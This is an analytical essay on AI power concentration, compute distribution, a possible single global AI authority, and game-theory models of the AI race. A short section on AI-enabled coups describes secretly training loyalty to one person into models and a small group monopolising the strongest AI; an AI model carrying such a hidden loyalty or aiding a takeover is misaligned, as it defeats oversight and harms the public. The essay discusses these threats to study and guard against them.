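No chief executive runs more than one of the leading AI developers, and there are enough developers to seriously limit any one executive's control. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The American three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta and SpaceX are spending heavily to join them.

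The leading American AI companies have similarly capable models. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all fell between 155 and 160 points. Eight points corresponded to about four months of progress, so the four companies were within roughly two months of one another, and the margins of error were wide enough that their true order could be different. The best Chinese model in the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was about four months behind OpenAI's.

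More recent estimates put China further behind. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. The gap may be widening, but these writers did not all measure it the same way, so four months on one scale could be the same lead as nine on another.

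Computing power, or compute, is more unevenly spread. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of these, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI laboratory 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These estimates have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

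Together the five frontier developers had about 6 million H100 equivalents. The world had more than 15 million by then, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). The five were therefore using at most about two fifths of the total. Other companies had enough to supply several new competitors, if they had the researchers and wanted to use it that way.

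OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In principle, the owners could cut off the companies that rent from them, but they have little reason to, since Microsoft and Amazon are each large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Siegler notes. SpaceX even rents some of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

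China has far less. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in November that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales figures. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger.

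A count of buildings in China misses the chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post for an estimate that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, China has about twelve times Horinger's compute outside its borders. Allowing for such uncertainties, the overall American advantage is perhaps seven to one, according to Wang, or nine to one, according to Parrack.

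A government could bind most of the developers in its own country at once, and the US government showed some of that power in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. No company could do the same to its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, which should make Amodei the executive most able to slow the frontier alone, yet Anthropic could take only one of his three proposed steps by itself. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists that step as letting in outside evaluators, and the other two as common limits among companies in democratic countries and an effort by those countries' governments to bring in authoritarian ones.

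### If the leader stops alone

Suppose the leading company is twelve months from building a model with some dangerous ability, and its nearest rival is three months behind. If the leader stops and the rival carries on at the same speed, the dangerous model arrives in month fifteen instead of month twelve. Even if the leader closed down entirely, the delay would still be three months.

A pause delays arrival by its own length or by the length of the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. If the leader stops for one month and then resumes, it still arrives first, in month thirteen. A three-month delay has some value, particularly if the leader spends it studying the most capable model in existence, or if others follow its example. But three months is optimistic for American companies that are about two months apart.

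This assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader. But the rival may train on the leader's outputs (called distillation), read its published research, hire its staff, or steal its model weights. The answer then changes a good deal, in both directions.

| What the rival does after the leader stops | When the dangerous model arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on at the same speed | Month 15 | 3 months |
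| Hires the leader's staff, rents its chips and goes a quarter faster | Month 12 | None |
| Steals the leader's current model at once, then carries on at the leader's old speed | Month 12 | None |
| Catches up by copying, then has nobody to copy and goes at half speed | Month 27 | 15 months |

In the last row, the rival needs three months to reach the point where the leader stopped. It then has to make twelve months' worth of the leader's progress on its own, which takes twenty-four months. More generally, if the lead is *L* months, the leader was *D* months from the dangerous model, and the rival alone moves at a fraction *r* of the leader's speed, the delay is *L* + *D*(1/*r* − 1). When *r* is 1, the delay is just the lead.

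Copying therefore makes a lead less secure while the leader keeps developing AI, but it can also make a halt more effective. Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil the models or steal the weights and secrets. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. They argue that a slowdown depends on how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed, which today's gap does not show.

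Nobody knows the value of *r* for China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. If Chinese laboratories on their own are that much slower, and six months behind, a halt by every American developer a year before the dangerous model is due would delay it by about seventeen months. One company halting alone could delay it by only three.

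There is reason to doubt the figure, because companies moving at half the Americans' speed would fall steadily further behind, and until recently Chinese models stayed within a few months of American ones. Either Chinese companies were making up the difference by copying, or their own research is faster than their compute suggests. In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts interviewed for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation. Better efficiency would also explain it, and Chinese companies would keep that efficiency when the Americans stop.

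We may soon have better evidence. Parekh reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American companies moved against three sources of help for Chinese developers at once: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation. If Chinese progress slows sharply over the next year, copying probably mattered a great deal. If it hardly slows, American companies that want to hold the frontier back will need China to hold back too.

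### The few companies that make the chips

Suppliers may be a better place to look for control than AI developers, because nearly all developers depend on the same few. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, including Google's. Their high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip fast enough to keep it busy, comes mainly from three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to make the machines that print the finest circuits. If any of these companies stopped supplying the industry, the growth of AI would slow within a year or two, whatever the developers wanted.

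Governments already use this dependence. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and the United States has restricted the sale of AI chips there since 2022. These controls hurt China, where Huawei is on course to produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Memory is one of the tightest limits on Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

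A government can also give its advantage away. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep export controls, estimated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

So the objection to premise 2 is right that control over AI is more concentrated than a list of developers suggests, but no single party has that control. The machines come from one country, most of the manufacturing is in another, and the memory comes largely from a third. The United States has great influence over all three, because their products contain American technology and are sold to American customers, but it has had to bargain for their cooperation. None of the companies could refuse to supply everybody without wrecking its own business, and none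 has shown any wish to.

Chip controls are also slow. Cutting off new chips leaves the millions already installed running, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Export controls also apply only to foreigners, so they don't make American developers, who build most of the leading models, any more careful.

### Blocking and steering

Many of the people and organizations involved can block something. A cloud company can cut off a customer, a government can refuse an export licence, and Zuckerberg can cancel a training run. Steering AI development is harder. It means deciding which systems people build, in what order, with what tests, and what happens when a test goes badly. Whoever steers has to keep making these decisions as the technology changes, and developers have to keep following them.

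Some blocks make steering harder. Stopping Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips slows them down, but it also gives them a reason to buy from Huawei, over which the US government has much less influence. If Huawei eventually makes good enough chips in large enough numbers, the US will have lost its best means of influencing Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so this shift is slow, but US officials cannot reverse it simply by granting export licences again.

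If the main danger is that someone builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, the imaginary ruler's power to shut any data centre on Earth would be most of what the world needs, and he could leave AI research to others. He would be less useful if the aim were to keep building AI and to do it safely, because withholding chips doesn't ensure that developers train their models carefully. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, in a world where "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful ones.

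Nvidia, or a government that licenses its sales, could try to turn one power into the other by supplying chips only to developers who accept certain tests and limits. American companies would then have as much reason to comply as Chinese ones, because they need new chips every year too. But whoever set the conditions would have to know which tests were worth requiring, which AISI and METR still have trouble working out. They would also have to check that customers were complying, perhaps through features built into the chips.

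## Should one authority be trusted with the decision?

A government that sold chips only to developers who followed its safety rules would have more power over AI than anyone has today. Whether it should have that power depends on three qualities that are easy to confuse. Authority is a lasting power to give orders that other people obey. An actor is trustworthy if it has the judgement and motives to use power well, and would keep them once it had power. Legitimacy is a right to decide that the people affected have good reason to accept.

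Authority, trustworthy judgement and legitimacy can each exist without the other two. Idi Amin had only authority after his 1971 coup in Uganda. Soldiers and officials carried out his orders, although he had no rightful claim to give them and used them to kill a great many Ugandans. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr showed trustworthy judgement in 1944, when he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before an arms race began. But he held no office, nobody had chosen him to speak for them, and Churchill suspected him of leaking secrets. Charles VI of France had only legitimacy. He was the rightful king by the rules of his day until he died in 1422, but he suffered long bouts of madness, and his relatives fought over who would govern for him.

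People may be uneasy about one person making a decision even when that person has both authority and legitimacy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters chose the president, yet most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI, where the head of OpenAI or Anthropic can release a model that might later help people harm millions. These chief executives have a weaker claim to such power than the president does, since they were not elected.

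### What a single authority could do

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow, so his idea is broader than a single trusted authority, which has to be an actor. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and his first example is a dangerous arms race.

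In a race, each developer takes less care than it would like because a rival may get ahead. If one authority governed all of them, an extra month of testing would delay a model by a month but would not let a rival get ahead. If evaluators could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, as happened with METR and Anthropic's July models, the authority could hold back the next model until they could.

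A single authority could also stop the least careful developer. Suppose five developers each finish a dangerous model, and each has a one in ten chance of mistaking it for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single authority with the same judgement would make the same mistake only 10 per cent of the time. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even when all the developers mean well.

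By the same arithmetic, though, the chance of a mistake would fall to one in 100,000 if all five developers had to agree before any of them went ahead. The real chance would be higher, because developers use similar tests and would make similar mistakes. Giving each of them a veto would also block many safe models.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes a broader case for strong government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

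Some people would use such a weapon even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would, which is over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Punishment would not deter them, so governments would have to catch every one beforehand. Other black balls would tempt states, for instance by rewarding whichever country struck first, and domestic policing would not help with those. Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited power to police individuals and no reliable means of solving global problems, and people have very mixed motives.

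He imagines a system of policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software sorts the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. At $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. AI may not yet call for anything so drastic, because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and a few hundred buildings are much easier to watch than eight billion people. But that advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the authority would have to act before publication.

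Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and reaches no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. But he argues against waiting to decide until a black ball is clearly visible, because countries can take decades to agree and the warning might come only days before the disaster. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making such disasters easier to cause and stresses the dangers of relying too much on government. For AI, much depends on whether the first serious warnings come early enough to act on.

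### One project instead of several

Some proposals would have a single authority develop AI as well as regulate it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme to race to AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wanted the government to take it away from "oligarchs". In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he suggested giving the owners $20 and bus fare, after readers thought he was proposing to rescue them.

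*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers nationalisation very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and the state's lack of capacity. It favours a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project, which could balance safety research against progress without pressure from competitors. It would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states and, if it succeeded, might become powerful compared with any one of them.

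Only the worldwide version would end the race everywhere. An American project would end it between American companies, but its effect on the race with China is much less clear. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that pooling all the chips might speed up American work and lengthen the lead, so the project could pause for longer. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or trying harder to steal the model weights. Forethought's best guess was that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but its firmest conclusion was that nobody should be confident either way.

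The most detailed plan is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which comes with a draft treaty. It is based on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites jointly. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, unless the project approved it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds.

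The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone and block any major decision, but would need roughly another 15 per cent of the votes to pass one. In one version of the rules, six of the nine founders would also have to agree. In practice the United States would be the single authority, though its allies could restrain it on the largest questions. Forethought offers the plan tentatively and expresses more doubt in a later footnote, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to solve alignment anyway.

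### What the authority would have to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic objection to central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The knowledge an economy runs on is never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses will soon be free. Hayek argued that planners could not collect all this in time to use it, whereas prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without sharing it.

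Knowledge about AI is scattered too. An engineer notices something odd in a training run, a bank's security staff see a new kind of attack, and a rival company finds a flaw the developer missed. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. It also notes that competition gives companies some reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and a single project would remove that reason.

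Hayek's argument is weaker against an authority that only forbids things. Prices don't reflect harm to people outside a sale, and Hayek accepted that a government might ban poisonous substances. An authority that stops training runs above a certain size has to know where the large data centres are and roughly what level of AI is too dangerous. An authority running the world's only AGI project would have to choose among research methods, safety tests and uses, with no competitor whose better results would expose a bad choice.

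Even an authority that only imposes bans has to decide when to lift them. During a halt, researchers can study existing models and improve their tests, but they can learn some things about a larger model only when somebody trains it. Waiting is therefore most useful when people have said in advance what evidence would satisfy them. An American project might also find it politically hard to wait. Forethought points out that if its founders justified it as the way to beat China, they would have trouble explaining a pause at the crucial time.

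### Who would guard the guardians

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and this has limited what they could do. Bostrom mentions in a note that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament.

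Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how advanced AI could remove a leader's need for people who might refuse his orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, he could openly replace these workers with systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI developer could secretly train a loyalty to himself into models that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a small group could keep the strongest models for itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones.

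A single project would deliberately create much of that last situation, because nobody outside it would have comparable models. Fewer independent experts would also be able to find a hidden loyalty. Forethought adds that one project would probably become more entangled with the US government than several would, partly because there is only one president to oversee them. The project and the government would then be less able to restrain each other.

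Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful abilities among several institutions. A single project could do all of this, but it would be hard to make sure it continued once it had enormous power. Without competitors, it would not have to sell its best models to keep its customers, so its leaders could stop sharing them whenever they chose.

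This danger is greater with future AI than with the AI of 2026, since a ruler today still needs human soldiers and police. AI progress therefore strengthens the case for an authority but would also make that authority harder to control. If governments set one up early, while it still depended on human staff, it would be easier to restrain at first, but its staff would have to notice when they were becoming unnecessary.

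### Undoing a mistake

A badly governed country can fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to them, or copy what they do better. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these corrections and, with good enough surveillance, might last forever. He adds that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. But people would need that variety most under a singleton that did not keep it.

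Forethought's treaty includes several measures meant to keep the project replaceable. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The project would split its encrypted model weights among the founders, and leaders from every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres.

Intelsat made the same kind of change in the 1970s, when permanent rules replaced the interim ones and gave the United States less weight. But holding the largest share of a satellite network never gave the Americans the means to overpower the other members. A country that controlled a superintelligence might see no need to renegotiate. The shutdown switches look like better protection than the deadline, provided they still work when needed. If any founder can use them, authority is also less concentrated than it first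 appears, because the project continues only while all nine governments allow it.

### Amodei and the cost of saying no

Amodei, who is close to holding this sort of power, has warned about people in his position. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to wield it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage of the essay in which he calls AI companies the "next tier of risk", after authoritarian governments. He wrote that they own or control large data centres, train the most capable models and know best how to use them, and that some could brainwash their enormous numbers of users. In February Fortune (2026) reported that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident".

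Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei should not set the pace of AI development. When Amodei called in September for slower progress at the frontier, Karpf accepted that Amodei had a conscience and believed what he wrote. But he argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, likewise complained that Amodei's fears were convenient for his business.

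A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a proposal, but it doesn't show that it's wrong. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who compete with Amodei, both responded favourably, which would be odd if the plan simply handed the market to Anthropic, though rules that suit all three might still keep out newcomers. Amodei also didn't ask to set the pace alone, since most of his plan depends on other companies and governments. Karpf's objection is strongest against letting the industry write and enforce its own rules. He wants public officials to do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

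Refusing every candidate is also risky, because the race to build AGI continues in the meantime. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that whoever first builds AGI gradually becomes a world government in all but name. In that case, people who reject every proposed authority would still get one, chosen by the winner of the race. Bostrom similarly argues that trying to prevent a singleton can sometimes be dangerous.

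Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestrained AI race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a single authority would cut that chance to 5 per cent but create a 10 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should prefer the authority, because the total risk falls from 20 per cent to 15. If the authority's chance of becoming a dictatorship is 20 per cent instead, the total is 25 per cent and the same person should prefer the race, unless the race might also produce a dictatorship. Nobody knows the true figures, but people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about a single authority because they differ on how likely it is to become a dictatorship.

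One less drastic choice is an authority that could only halt dangerous training. It would hold fewer models, need less knowledge and have less to gain from staying in power than an authority that built superintelligence itself. It would still need a way to make powerful countries obey.

### The Baruch Plan

Powerful countries may resist an authority before it exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing for supremacy in AI risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the AI. If a government believes that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it has a reason to act first. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would keep such weapons safe, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear could make governments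 quick to shoot in a crisis.

In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority to control atomic energy, a technology comparable to advanced AI. A group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, drafted the original plan in March. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He called the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

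Baruch wanted an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It would also license safer uses, do its own research and send inspectors into every country. A government that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working.

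On 24 July the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its veto while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified time. Gromyko had already proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The American test of an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, 17 days after Baruch's speech, did not make the Soviet Union's risk look any smaller.

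A fairer offer might also have failed. Stalin was already building a bomb. According to UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, he and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no practical effect because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

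The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies in the Manhattan Project had helped, but Bostrom notes that Soviet scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on this history, expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak even under security as tight as that of Oppenheimer's laboratory, leaving rival teams close behind. A project that planned to build up a lead and then use it to work on safety might therefore have very little time to do so.

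At the height of the Cold War, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Bostrom sees this as a warning about what happens without strong global government, because even though everyone accepted the danger, decades of effort removed only part of it. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because of treaties and inspections, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments achieved this without the authority Baruch wanted, though they also had some luck.

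The United States would be in a weaker position if it made a similar offer for AI. In 1946 it was the only country with the bomb, and it still could not persuade its main rival to accept an authority in which the Americans expected to have the majority. China already has its own frontier developers, and under the treaty Forethought drafted, it would join as a non-founding member of a project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the votes.

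## When separate actors can coordinate without a ruler

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war without the authority Baruch proposed, largely because each expected that a war would harm it as well. Premise 4, that safety needs a single actor with understanding, control and trustworthiness, implies that AI developers could not restrain themselves in a similar way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a good place to start testing that claim.

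### Two developers, slowing or racing

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. Their payoffs combine profit, safety and anything else they care about. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A developer that slows down while its rival races gets 0. The kind of problem they face depends on how much a developer gets by racing alone.

| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival slows | Its payoff if the rival races |
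|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

When racing alone yields 4, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a developer that fully believes its rival will slow still does better by racing.

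When racing alone is worth 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least one half. The developers can coordinate without a ruler if each has a good enough reason to expect the other to slow.

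People disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing. It rejects that case on the grounds that racing brings risks of its own, may win less than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, including the chance of doom. This is useful because the answer depends on those estimates. A chief executive who thinks a reckless race has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone may prefer racing while others hold back to everyone holding back, while a more worried one may prefer the reverse. Better evidence of danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without anyone gaining power over anyone else.

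If the developers really are in a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for racing can get them out of it. Suppose a developer that races has probability *d* of being caught and losing *F*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *dF* on average. When *dF* exceeds 1, that is less than the 3 from slowing. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the penalty has to be more than 2. If the chance is one in ten, it has to be more than 10, which is two and a half times the highest payoff from racing. A government could impose the penalty, but so could customers, insurers or a chip supplier.

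A rival can also punish cheating if the two developers will meet again. Suppose they choose every few months whether to slow down or race, and each slows down until the other races, then races forever. A developer that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while one that cooperates gets 3 in every round. If there is always a probability *q* of another round, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *q*) and cheating is worth 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperating is worth more when *q* is above one third, a condition that companies should easily meet if they expect to be in business next year.

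An AI race, however, might have a last round. If speeding up once more would give a developer a permanent lead, its rival would have no later round in which to punish it. And if both developers expect that last round, each has less reason to cooperate in the one before.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this sort, in which the first team to build a powerful AI ends the contest. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s* and the highest score wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions.

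The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting somebody else win. In exchange, it adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

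*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* is large, ability matters much more than corner-cutting, which makes everyone safer. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
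|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely throughout this table. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two. This happens because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

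Halving enmity between rivals helps a great deal and doesn't require anyone to take charge. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. For example, a company that expected a share of its rival's success would have less reason to take a risk to beat it.

Surprisingly, teams can face a greater risk of disaster when they know one another's capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, which is just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it by taking more risk. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. American developers who know they are within about two months of one another would be badly placed in this model. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, teams are safer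 when they know everybody's capability than when they know only their own.

The teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so the model does not show whether restraint would last in a longer contest. It is better read as a warning about what happens if the contest reaches a last round.

### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

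In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The three economists also warn that fewer resources don't always mean less danger, because when there are few firms, giving each of them more can leave more for safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference one company's example would make. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them. The danger period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a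 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their combined value, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

The gap is so large because a racing company will accept a month's delay only for a large gain in safety. Acting together, the three companies would accept the delay if it reduced the total hazard by 0.25 per cent, which is enough to make up for the wait. A racing company would need a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 points make up for the wait, 0.5 are needed because the company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and about 7.5 because delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

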